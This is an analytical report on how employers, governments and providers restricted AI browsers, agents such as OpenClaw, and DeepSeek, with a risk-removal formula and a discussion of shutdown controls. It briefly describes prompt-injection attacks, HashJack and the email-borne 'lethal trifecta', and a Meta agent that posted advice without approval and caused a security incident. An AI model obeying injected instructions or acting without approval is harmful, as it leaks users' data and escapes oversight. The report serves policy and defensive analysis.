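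The risk of a data leak is a stronger reason to block AI browsers than the risk of a wrong booking. A wrongly booked flight costs a few hundred dollars, and a firm can limit that loss by requiring approval for purchases. A leaked client file cannot be recalled, and filtering out suspicious websites does little to prevent prompt injection. In November 2025 the security company Cato Networks described HashJack, an attack that adds instructions to the web address of a genuine site. The AI browser can then return phishing links or leak data, although the site itself is harmless.

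The critics mostly accepted that the risks were real. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and that employers should assess the particular AI service behind each browser. Security Boulevard argued that Gartner had blamed the browser for dangers that come from agents and cloud services generally. An employee can also paste a confidential document into a chatbot in an ordinary browser. Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom have AI assistants too, and few employers can do without all three.

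This is a stronger argument against relying on a browser ban alone than against having one. An employee who pastes a document into a chatbot has chosen to share that document, whereas the sidebar also sends whatever is open. Employers can restrict Microsoft's assistants as well, though the settings are scattered. Security Boulevard also predicted that staff would always find workarounds, but gave no figures. If only some did, the ban would still prevent some harm.

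The ban also required little change at most companies at the time. Cyberhaven, which tracks how data moves through its corporate customers' systems, found shortly after Atlas came out that 27.7% of enterprises had at least one employee who had downloaded it. A single download was enough to include a company with 20,000 staff. Atlas was on only 1.7% of corporate Macs, so a firm with 1,000 Macs would typically have had to remove it from 17. At a few companies, up to 10% of the workforce used it.

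Cyberhaven also gives figures by industry: 67% for technology, 50% for pharmaceuticals and 40% for finance. It calls these shares of users, but they add up to more than 100%, so they are probably the shares of companies in each industry where somebody had downloaded Atlas. If so, many finance companies, where a leak could do great damage, already had Atlas to remove. Atlas had about 62 corporate downloads for every one of Comet, though Comet's downloads rose sixfold in the week Atlas was released.

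These figures could have been a baseline for measuring the response to Gartner's advice, but there seem to be no matching figures from after it. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), which updates its data to June, covers chatbots, coding assistants and desktop apps but does not count AI browsers separately. Even a fall in Atlas installations would be hard to interpret, since people often try a new browser for a week and go back to the old one. A better test would compare companies that blocked AI browsers with similar companies that did not.

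*Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (Martins, 2026) reports that in November Gartner's analysts called careless AI consumption the biggest drag on AI's momentum. This more recent and broader message supports more control over AI in general, but it does not show whether Gartner still wants companies to block every AI browser. The title of its original advice, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, implied that the block would end at some point.

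### The European Parliament's switch-off

In February 2026, the European Parliament disabled only the AI features built into the devices it issues, including tools that summarise web pages. It left email, calendars and other everyday apps alone. According to The Next Web, it refused to say which manufacturers or operating systems were affected. Accounts differ on which devices the decision covered. The Next Web mentions tablets and smartphones, while Computing, which relies on messages seen by Politico, includes laptops.

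The European Parliament's IT department made the decision and managed the devices. Lawmakers did not have to read a warning or find a setting, so the restriction avoided several steps where advisories fail. In Australia, the department that runs Parliament's network said that politicians' needs made restrictions hard to impose. The European department may have had an easier job because the features were new and few people relied on them for work.

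The Parliament's IT department could enforce the restriction only on the Parliament's own devices. For personal phones and tablets, it could only give advice. It suggested that lawmakers review their AI settings, keep work emails and documents away from tools that scan content, and be careful with outside AI apps that ask for broad access. A lawmaker who ignored this advice and read work email on a personal phone could still have the same kind of assistant summarising the same confidential messages.

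The evidence that the features were switched off is an internal email from the office that controls the settings. That is fairly good evidence, and certainly better than a memo asking staff to change the settings themselves. But a large organisation has new devices, old devices and devices that rarely connect, so the change may not have reached all of them. Nobody seems to have published a check of how many devices had the features off.

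The IT department's support desk complained that some features sent data to the cloud for tasks the device could have done itself. Computing describes the restriction as temporary, until the department had worked out what information the features shared and whether all the processing could stay on the device.

It is unclear whether the department has finished that assessment or turned anything back on. By July the Parliament was building its own AI platform, which could either replace the disabled features or exist alongside them.

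### Company bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 under another name. Users send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check in for a flight.

To do these things, the agent needs private data, a way to communicate with the outside world, and access to content from strangers, such as incoming email. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that one researcher called this combination a "lethal trifecta". A prompt injection in a stranger's email can make the agent send out the private data through the same channels it uses for legitimate work. Removing any one of the three would block this theft, but it would also make the agent much less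 useful. Many employers banned the whole product instead.

Kakao, the company behind South Korea's main messaging app, is the clearest case. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) quotes Kakao as saying it had issued a notice restricting OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices to protect its information. Naver, a search company, and Danggeun, a second-hand marketplace, had also notified their employees, but the claim that they were blocking access comes only from unnamed reports. Kakao's mention of its network suggests that it also blocked the tool technically, but a notice to staff does not prove this.

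Meta's reported ban on the AI agent OpenClaw was a warning from one executive to one team, not a company-wide ban. *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (OECD, 2026) lists Meta among the companies that banned the agent, but that entry is an AI-generated summary, which the OECD says does not represent its official views. Attack of the Fanboy, retelling a Wired report, says the executive told the team that anyone who installed OpenClaw on a regular work laptop could lose their job. The warning would have been binding enough for the people who heard it, but it seems to have left room for using the agent on a separate machine.

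Smaller firms acted early. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Valere, which develops technology for other organisations, banned OpenClaw after an employee mentioned it internally on 29 January 2026. Its chief executive, Guy Pistone, feared that an agent with access to a programmer's computer could reach cloud services and clients' data. Grad, an executive at another firm, described a policy of "mitigate first, investigate second" and warned staff on 26 January, before any of them had installed OpenClaw.

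Early bans may well work best, and one seemed to work at the Australian infrastructure provider that reported no shadow AI. But a firm like Grad's has no earlier use to compare with, so even an honest report of full compliance would be little evidence of the warning's effect.

In March 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its own agents, similar to OpenClaw, had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). Another employee reportedly followed the advice and caused a security incident that gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Forbidding OpenClaw protects a company from that product's flaws, but not from those of similar agents the company has approved or built.

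### Notices to Chinese banks and state agencies

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg. Two of the central bodies responsible did not immediately answer questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*).

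The notices varied. Some barred employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices allowed OpenClaw with prior approval, so they were not bans. Headlines left out these differences. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes a complete ban in its title, but its text refers to a warning. The article also mentions two public documents: security guidelines from a national vulnerability database and a warning from the central bank about AI in finance.

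Some organisations also had to tell their superiors if they had already installed OpenClaw, so that someone could check the machines and possibly remove the software. This is more than most employers did, and someone in the Chinese government may now have a rough count of installations. Any such count would probably be too low, because employees who expect to lose a useful tool, and perhaps to get into trouble, have good reason not to report it.

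Staff also got the opposite message. Several Chinese cities, including Shenzhen and Wuxi, were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built products on OpenClaw. Tencent, Alibaba and other technology companies had released their own versions that users could install with one click. The Star does not make clear whether the notices covered all of these versions. If they named only OpenClaw, an employee could follow the wording and still run an almost identical agent.

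### Why a scan could not measure compliance

In February 2026, around the time of the Korean bans, the security company SecurityScorecard began scanning the internet for OpenClaw installations that outsiders could reach. The company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours, and the count soon passed 135,000. Just over 35% had flaws that would let an attacker run commands on the machine and gain whatever access the agent had.

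SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a much lower figure from the same scan, 28,663 internet addresses with exposed control panels in 76 countries. Both figures may be right, because several installations can share one address and the scan kept finding more. The 135,000 installations do not necessarily belong to 135,000 different companies, or even to that many people.

This count does not show whether staff were ignoring the bans. An internet address usually identifies a hosting company or home broadband provider, not the user's employer, so most of the exposed installations could have belonged to hobbyists whom no ban covered. Like other outside scans, this one also missed machines behind a firewall, so a company could have a hundred forbidden installations without adding to the total.

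The trend in exposure is no more informative than the level, because growth in new users would hide even full compliance with the bans. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard pointed out that exposure normally falls after the first scan for a flaw, as owners install patches. With OpenClaw it rose, because new users were arriving faster than existing ones were securing or removing their installations.

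Suppose 1,000 organisations had banned OpenClaw, each had ten installations, and 5% of those 10,000 were exposed. If every organisation then removed every copy, the count of exposed installations would fall by 500, less than 0.4% of 135,000. The count had risen by about 95,000 from the first day of scanning to reach 135,000.

Measuring compliance would require checks inside organisations that have a ban. A software inventory taken before and after the notice would be a good start, and network records could show whether blocked machines were still trying to connect. Canale and Soulis found that agents are hard to detect, but their scanner did recognise commercial ones, and OpenClaw is at least a known product. None of the accounts of Kakao, Valere or the Chinese banks includes such a check.

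### Agents after the bans

Interest in OpenClaw has since fallen considerably. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, places the peak in March 2026. Bans may have contributed to the decline, but tools that spread this quickly often lose casual users just as quickly.

In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's blog, Lin (2026) says that IT departments in most organisations ban agents like OpenClaw by default. Lin based this on feedback from organisations and was announcing a product meant to solve the problem, so "most" is an impression rather than a measured share. The project is unlikely to have invented the claim, though, because it is unflattering to OpenClaw.

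If Lin is right, the bans influenced the software even where nobody verified them. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger isolation from the rest of the computer, permissions based on a person's role, approval controls and audit records. OpenClaw Enterprise, announced a month later and then unfinished, would give organisations central control over their agents. Employers that could only ban OpenClaw in January may therefore soon be able to restrict it instead. It is unclear whether any company that banned it has changed its position.

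Employers adopted coding agents quickly in the same months as the bans, so they were not rejecting agents in general. Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic, found that 75% of the organisations in its data were using Anthropic's Claude Code by July 2026 and 58% were using OpenAI's Codex, up from below 1% for each a year earlier. An organisation may count as a user even if only a few programmers have the tool, so these percentages overstate how much work agents were doing.

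Outside programming, the number of people using the desktop versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot grew by 43.2% between January and June, according to Cyberhaven. Claude accounted for all of the growth, while the other two lost users. These apps can read local files and carry out actions, the same abilities that worried employers about OpenClaw. Each is probably less risky than an agent that an employee downloaded at home, because customers can hold the companies behind them to a contract and many of the apps have central settings. Even so, a company that fully enforced its OpenClaw ban could have ended the year with far more agents on its machines than it had at the start.

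### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments began restricting DeepSeek in early 2025, mainly over data leaks and security. That February, Australia directed government bodies to remove and block DeepSeek's products, which was binding, unlike Gartner's advice. It is unclear how fully they have complied. The direction alone does not show that they blocked the products, especially since Australian agencies have often overrated their own security. Verifying compliance would require traffic records or an audit.

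The best measurement of DeepSeek blocking comes from private traffic data. Netskope's review of 2025 reports that 43% of organisations were actively blocking DeepSeek. Netskope counts a block as active only if it stops somebody who tries to use the app, so the figure is much better than a survey answer.

In at least 43% of these organisations, somebody was still trying to reach DeepSeek, though some of these people may have clicked a link without knowing about the rule. Some of the other 57% may also have blocked DeepSeek, without anyone running into the block. The 43% figure confirms only that the block was on, and does not cover what staff do on their own phones.

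Netskope's customers are not typical either, because they have all bought software that can block websites. Among them, 90% were blocking at least one generative AI app, and the average organisation was blocking ten. A small firm without such software could issue the same ban but have no way to enforce it. The data also do not separate the government bodies that had received binding orders from other customers, so they can't be used to judge Australia's government bodies.

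Organisations seem to block what they can easily do without. The app they blocked most often, at 45%, was ZeroGPT, which tries to detect whether AI wrote a text. 77% of organisations were using ChatGPT, which can receive confidential documents just as easily. A company that blocks DeepSeek loses little if its staff have another chatbot, so the 43% figure for DeepSeek is a poor guide to how many would give up their main chatbot. Half of the organisations had no enforceable rules on what data staff could put into permitted apps.

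Netskope calls blocking very effective because the number of AI apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the average organisation went from using six to eight. This is weak evidence, because most of the new apps were probably obscure and few organisations would have used them even without blocks. The number of people using AI apps tripled over the same year, so blocking individual products did not stop the growth in use.

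The data contain one hint that organisations relax blocks. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been among the most frequently blocked apps, but its use began to climb in April 2025 and reached 28% of organisations. Netskope attributes this to organisations experimenting with Grok despite earlier restrictions. The figures do not follow individual companies, so some of the growth may have come from organisations that had never blocked it.

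At the end of 2025 Netskope expected more organisations to block every AI app not on an approved list. By July 2026, however, it was reporting that the move from personal accounts to company ones had stalled around March, and that 44% of AI users still used a personal app for at least some of their work. Netskope concluded that organisations had chosen to limit what staff could do with unapproved apps instead of trying to move everybody off them.

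### The cases compared

"Unclear" in this table means that the accounts of the case do not settle the question.

| Case | Who gave the instruction | Was it binding? | Was it technically enforced? | What was measured afterwards? | Was it later relaxed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI browsers | Gartner | No | Each company's choice | No known block rate | Unclear |
| European Parliament | Its IT department | Yes on official devices, no on personal ones | Yes, according to its own email | No known check of devices | Meant to be temporary, present state unclear |
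| OpenClaw at Kakao | The company | Yes, for staff | Unclear | No known check | Unclear |
| OpenClaw at Naver and Danggeun | The companies | Yes, for staff | Reportedly | No known check | Unclear |
| OpenClaw at Meta | One executive | For one team | Unclear | No known check | Unclear |
| OpenClaw at Chinese state bodies | Chinese authorities, according to anonymous sources | Some notices banned it, others required approval | Some bodies had to report installations for checks | No known public count | Unclear |
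| DeepSeek in Australian government | Department of Home Affairs | Yes | The direction required it | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek at Netskope's customers | Each organisation | Yes, for staff | Yes, at 43% of them | Attempts that the block stopped | Unclear |

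## How much AI risk restriction by deployers can remove

Hardly any of the organisations that banned AI tools have shown that the tools are gone. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies on deployers to monitor risky AI systems and stop using them if something looks wrong.

### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer of a "high-risk" AI system to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.

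This duty is binding, unlike Gartner's advice on AI browsers, but it depends on what the deployer notices. A bank that barely looks at its credit-scoring system will seldom have reason to think it dangerous, though it would be neglecting its duty to monitor. The provider also writes the instructions, and where its own duties under the Act leave it a choice, it can either build a restriction into the product or put it in the instructions and rely on customers to follow it.

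The duty has not started. The National Law Review reports that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards, which set out what companies should do and what authorities should check, were not ready.

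Even after 2027, most of the restrictions that organisations have tried so far will remain voluntary. An assistant that summarises email is probably not a high-risk system, although it could become one if the personnel department used it to rank job applicants.

Some deployers also seem to think the duties belong to somebody else. In a piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner who prepares companies for the Act describes a common belief that Article 26 is "the vendor's job". They also kept finding that deployers lacked evidence of what they had done. This is one person's experience from before the delay, which gave deployers more time to prepare.

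Providers leave restrictions to customers too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, including OpenAI itself, companies that host models, deployers and users to "secure the systems they control". That is sensible, but in practice the provider decides how much the customer must control. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode leaves a company's administrator to judge which connected apps are safe, and Microsoft leaves administrators to find the several settings that turn off Copilot.

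### A rough estimate

A simple formula gives an idea of how much risk such an arrangement could remove:

share of risk removed = reach × adoption × coverage × persistence × (1 − substitution).

- *Reach* is the share of the risk that lies with organisations that receive the instruction and are able to act on it.
- *Adoption* is the share of that risk that lies with organisations that impose the restriction because of the instruction. Those that would have imposed it anyway don't count.
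- *Coverage* is the share of the risk inside those organisations that the restriction applies to. Forgotten machines, exceptions and parts of the feature that the switch misses all reduce it.
- *Persistence* is the share of the time that the restriction stays in force.
- *Substitution* is the share of the removed risk that returns because staff or attackers move to another route. If the new route is much more dangerous, this can exceed 1.

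Suppose a security agency advises organisations to switch off an AI feature. The advice reaches 90% of the risk, 60% of that is in organisations that act on it, the setting covers 80% of the risk there and stays on 90% of the time, and 30% of the benefit is lost to substitution. The share removed is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 27%.

Now suppose the provider turns the feature off by default. The change reaches everybody, and 95% is a plausible guess for each of the next three factors, since customers have to do something to escape it. With the same substitution, the share removed is

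1 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 60%.

The default removes more than twice as much risk as the advice, mostly because its adoption is higher. If adoption of the advice rose from 0.6 to 0.95 and nothing else changed, the advice would remove 43% of the risk. With these numbers, neither approach could remove more than 70%, even with full compliance, because substitution restores the other 30%.

### How good the inputs are

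Adoption has the best evidence, but 0.6 looks high for non-binding advice. In the experiments with warnings, the largest gap between warned organisations and the control group was about 45 percentage points. Organisations in general fixed only 40% of the flaws on CISA's list by the deadline. Macro restriction reached 81% in Australia's federal bodies, but many of them were under a binding rule. All these figures come from older kinds of software, and most concern flaws that nobody wanted to keep.

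In the researchers' warning campaigns, the share of messages that reached recipients ranged from about 6% to nearly all, so an average would be meaningless. For a warning that makes the news, 90% is a reasonable figure.

For coverage and persistence, there are examples but no rates. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) records a fault of about 21 hours in ChatGPT workspaces for companies and universities. Features such as Agent and Deep Research were missing, unavailable or "unexpectedly enabled even when toggled off". If that were the only lapse in a year, persistence would still be 99.8%. Lapses that go unnoticed reduce persistence far more because they last longer. If an organisation takes three months to notice that Microsoft has replaced the product its off-switch controlled, its persistence for that year is 75%.

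The figure for substitution is a guess. Attackers switched to other methods when macros were blocked, and surveys show that staff use unapproved tools, but we can't tell from either how much of the harm comes back.

If adoption of the advice ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and substitution from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of risk removed ranges from about 10% to about 47%, which is wide enough to change the conclusion. The 27% estimate is therefore useful for comparing policies and finding the weakest step, but not as a forecast.

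### When the factors move together

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the factors are related. Suppose half of the risk lies with careful organisations, where adoption is 0.9 and coverage 0.95, and half with careless ones, where they are 0.3 and 0.65. The averages are 0.6 and 0.8, as in the advice example, and their product is 48%. But the true figure is

(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65) / 2 = 52.5%,

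because the organisations that adopt the restriction are mostly the ones that apply it thoroughly. This raises the final estimate from 27% to about 30%. Something like this probably happens in practice, since Australian bodies that managed one protection tended to manage the others.

The formula would be exact if researchers measured coverage only among organisations that had adopted the restriction, persistence only where it had been applied, and so on. But the figures come from different groups of organisations in different countries, so the formula doesn't capture how they are related.

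A more serious error makes the estimate too high. The formula needs the share of risk that complying organisations account for, but surveys measure the share of organisations that comply. Organisations that hardly use a feature find it easiest to give up, and they are usually the ones where it was doing least harm. If 60% of organisations comply but they account for only 30% of the risk, the estimate for advice falls by half, to about 14%. Netskope's customers blocked an AI-text detector more often than any other app, which suggests this is a real problem.

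The history of macros suggests that substitution also tends to rise as more organisations comply, so using 0.3 in both examples may overstate the default's advantage. If substitution were 0.1 under the advice and 0.5 under the default, the advice would remove 35% of the risk and the default 43%. The default's advantage would shrink from 33 percentage points to 8.

### Harm to one deployer and harm to everyone

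The estimate so far adds up risk across organisations, which is fair if each deployer mostly harms itself. Suppose 20 firms each use an assistant that may leak their own documents, and each has an 81% chance of switching it off, the rate that Australian federal bodies reported for macros. On average, about 16 will switch it off, and they are safer whatever the other four do, so partial compliance prevents a large part of the total harm.

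It is much less reassuring if a single unrestricted deployer can harm everyone. If the 20 firms decide independently, the chance that at least one of them leaves the feature on is

1 − 0.81²⁰ ≈ 98.5%.

For a 90% chance that all 20 deployers comply, each would need about a 99.5% chance of complying. With 1,000 deployers, each would need about a 99.99% chance. None of the figures for older software is close to either level.

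An unrestricted deployer does not always cause a disaster, however. If each one does so with probability *q* in a year, and each of *n* deployers complies with probability *c*, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − [1 − (1 − *c*)*q*]ⁿ.

For 20 deployers and a *q* of 1%, this chance is 18% if nobody complies and 3.7% if each complies with probability 0.81. For a *q* of 50%, disaster is almost certain if nobody complies and still 86% likely with the same partial compliance. So partial compliance works quite well against rare accidents, even if the damage would spread to everyone, but badly against anything that an unrestricted deployer is likely to cause.

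Restriction by deployers does least to reduce the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs to find only one deployer that left the feature on, or can become a deployer. Nobody who wants an AI model to help design a dangerous virus will follow advice to turn that ability off, and these people account for nearly all of the risk.

The result also depends on the assumption that the firms act independently. If all 20 firms rely on one IT contractor, which either applies the restriction to every client or forgets it, the chance that at least one is unrestricted is only 19%. But if the contractor forgets, all 20 are exposed.

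### Corrections by the provider

If the danger comes from the least careful customer, the provider is better placed to act than the customers are. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out what a provider can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They divide the options into five groups:

- limits on users, such as banning some or allowing only approved ones
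- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- limits on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or preventing the model from setting itself new tasks
- limits on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications
- shutdown, from withdrawing the model to deleting it

A provider can combine these restrictions, but an exception that is harmless for one kind of danger can make a restriction ineffective against another. In one invented scenario, criminals and political operatives misuse agents after a company raises its limit on prompts per hour. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as energy and the emergency services. In another, attackers have learned to get past a model's filters, and the company cuts off everyone, including approved customers, because attackers might break into their accounts.

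These measures can also cause harm. Products that customers have built on a model may stop working if the provider withdraws it, which could lead to deaths in some industries. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want providers to reserve, in their contracts, the right to restrict a model, and to make customers keep a fallback. They point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model, after three days. Both were so new that hardly anyone depended on them. A provider would find it much harder to withdraw a model that had been running customer services for two years.

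How much harm a restriction prevents also depends on how quickly it takes effect. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, less time than most organisations would need to decide on a response. For failures this fast, O'Brien and colleagues suggest restrictions that trigger automatically.

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system, built for the company's own research, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores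 recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software blocks all such requests until Control Room is working again.

Most workplace restrictions lack that last property. If an administrator's policy stops working, the AI feature usually comes back on.

The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which may be much longer. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop. The figure also applies to research jobs, and OpenAI has separate procedures for taking down services for customers, so it does not show how quickly the company could remove a feature from ChatGPT. OpenAI would probably want to be surer before stopping a service for customers, because a mistake could interrupt thousands of businesses,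 rather than just waste some computing time.

### Why providers keep features on

A provider that restricts a feature may lose customers to a competitor that does not. O'Brien and colleagues say it could also face damage to its reputation, lost revenue and lawsuits from customers whose products break. The most cautious company bears these losses first, and its rivals may gain from them. If providers expect this, each has a reason to wait for another to act first.

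*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and its statement that its own pause in training hurt its competitive position. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued, days before OpenAI's move, that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were heading for stock market listings. Their disagreement was about developing models, not removing features from customers, but the incentive to avoid holding back is much the same, and it may be stronger for a feature that already earns money.

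Some of this can be fixed. Providers could promise refunds in advance, so that nobody has to argue about money during an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues also mention mutual insurance clubs like those shipowners use. AI companies could form similar clubs to share the losses of a member that had to withdraw a model. A regulator could go further and require competitors to restrict the same capability on the same day.

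### What a regulator can do

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office investigate, inspect premises, and restrict, withdraw or recall certain AI systems, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. If a company defies the Office's orders, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

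These powers are aimed at providers. The Office's exclusive authority covers a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the provider's group of companies. This makes practical sense because an order to one provider can change what millions of people can do, rather than changing only one organisation.

Regulators are slow, though: if a national authority suspects a breach and asks the AI Office to investigate, the Office has up to four months just to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. The Office also cannot switch anything off itself, so an order to stop may take a long time to carry out unless the provider has built something like Control Room for its customers' features.

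| Who holds the switch | What it can restrict | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own use | Knows what the feature is worth and what it could damage there | Cannot restrain anybody else |
| Provider | All use of the models it hosts | Can act quickly and for every customer | Loses money and may break customers' products |
| Regulator | Products on its market, through orders | Can make competitors act together | Slow, and depends on the provider to carry out the order |

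### Open-weight models

All of this assumes the provider still controls the model. An *open-weight* model is one whose *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

Someone who runs a downloaded model has no account for the provider to block, and their prompts do not pass through the provider's servers, where it could filter them or cap the number sent per hour. The provider can publish a corrected version, but people can keep the old one and pass it on. They can also train the model further, which may add abilities or undo refusals the provider trained into it. The provider has equally little control over a thief who copies the weights of a closed model.

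Cloud companies could recover a little control. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large deployments run on rented computers in big data centres, and the owners of those centres could shut down a dangerous deployment. Someone would first have to trace the harm to the right data centre. Shutdowns also wouldn't stop a model small enough to run on a home computer.

The law also has gaps. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

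With an open-weight model, deployers are almost the only ones who can restrict anything after release. A careful organisation, such as a hospital, can run the model on its own machines with no internet access and no tools. It then sends no data to a provider, which was a worry for the European Parliament. But people who want the dangerous capability can keep it, and the provider cannot later take it away. For harms that one user can inflict on everyone, the decision that matters is whether to publish the weights.

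### The case for leaving restrictions to deployers

Deployers often know things that nobody else does. A provider can see that a million customers have an agent that reads email, but not which of them handle medical records and which sell garden furniture. The feature's value varies just as much between customers. A restriction that would be right for a clinic may create a good deal of extra work for a furniture shop and protect almost nothing, and only somebody who knows both businesses could choose a different setting for each.

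Restriction by deployers is also more proportionate. If a feature is dangerous for 5% of customers, a provider that removes it for everyone deprives the other 95% of a feature that isn't dangerous for them. Those customers will complain, as they did about macros, and the provider may then give in or choose a weaker restriction. Article 26 of the Act also allows for local differences by letting deployers decide how to organise the human oversight that the provider has asked for.

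Moreover, nobody has to choose a single layer of protection. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends restrictions after release as a supplement to testing before it, because tests may miss some risks and new uses can create others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* takes a similar approach, combining safer training, isolated computers, blocking and monitoring. If a provider's default removes 60% of the risk and advice to deployers removes 27% of what remains, together they remove

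1 − (0.4 × 0.73) ≈ 71%.

This is optimistic if the two layers fail in the same cases. An organisation that has overridden the provider's default because it wants the feature is unlikely to turn it off after an agency warns it. But the layers can complement each other, since a deployer can limit which files an agent may open while the provider filters what the model produces.

These arguments are convincing for leaks, wrong bookings and other harm that stays mostly within the organisation. They are weaker where a breach also harms outsiders, because the deployer has less reason to consider their losses. Local knowledge does not protect against a deployer who intends the harm.

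### What would make deployers' restrictions more effective

Four changes would help, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how much. All the numbers here are assumptions that start from the 27% for advice.

| Change | Assumed effect | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27% |
| Expiring exceptions | Coverage rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 31% |
| Independent checks | Coverage and persistence rise to 0.95 | 34% |
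| Approved alternative | Substitution falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 35% |
| Safe default | Reach rises to 1 and adoption to 0.95 | 48% |
| All four | All of the above | 77% |

A safe default removes the most risk because it takes effect even in organisations that do nothing. It still lets deployers use much of their local knowledge, since those that need the feature can turn it on. Providers should find it easiest to set a safe default for a new feature, as Microsoft did with Recall.

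If the feature is popular, an approved alternative is more valuable than it looks in the table. Adoption would probably rise too, if staff switch to the alternative.

Australian auditors found that deployers overrate themselves, so independent checks matter. A useful check would test whether the feature runs on a sample of machines, rather than rely on a copy of the policy. The six months of logs required by the AI Act could support such checks for high-risk systems, but logs from an approved system don't show whether someone is using a chatbot on their phone. Checks would also provide the missing figures for coverage and persistence, which may be their greatest value at the moment.

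Exceptions should end on a fixed date unless somebody renews them. Suppose an organisation grants new exceptions to 5% of its users each year. If none expires, 20% of users have one after four years. If each lasts a year and managers renew half, the share is just over 9%. Managers have to consider each renewal properly, which is difficult when there are many. Claude Code's users approved nearly everything the agent asked for, and a manager with 300 renewals to sign might not be much more selective. The list would be short enough to read if the organisation asked for a reason for each renewal and sent managers only the exceptions used in the past year.
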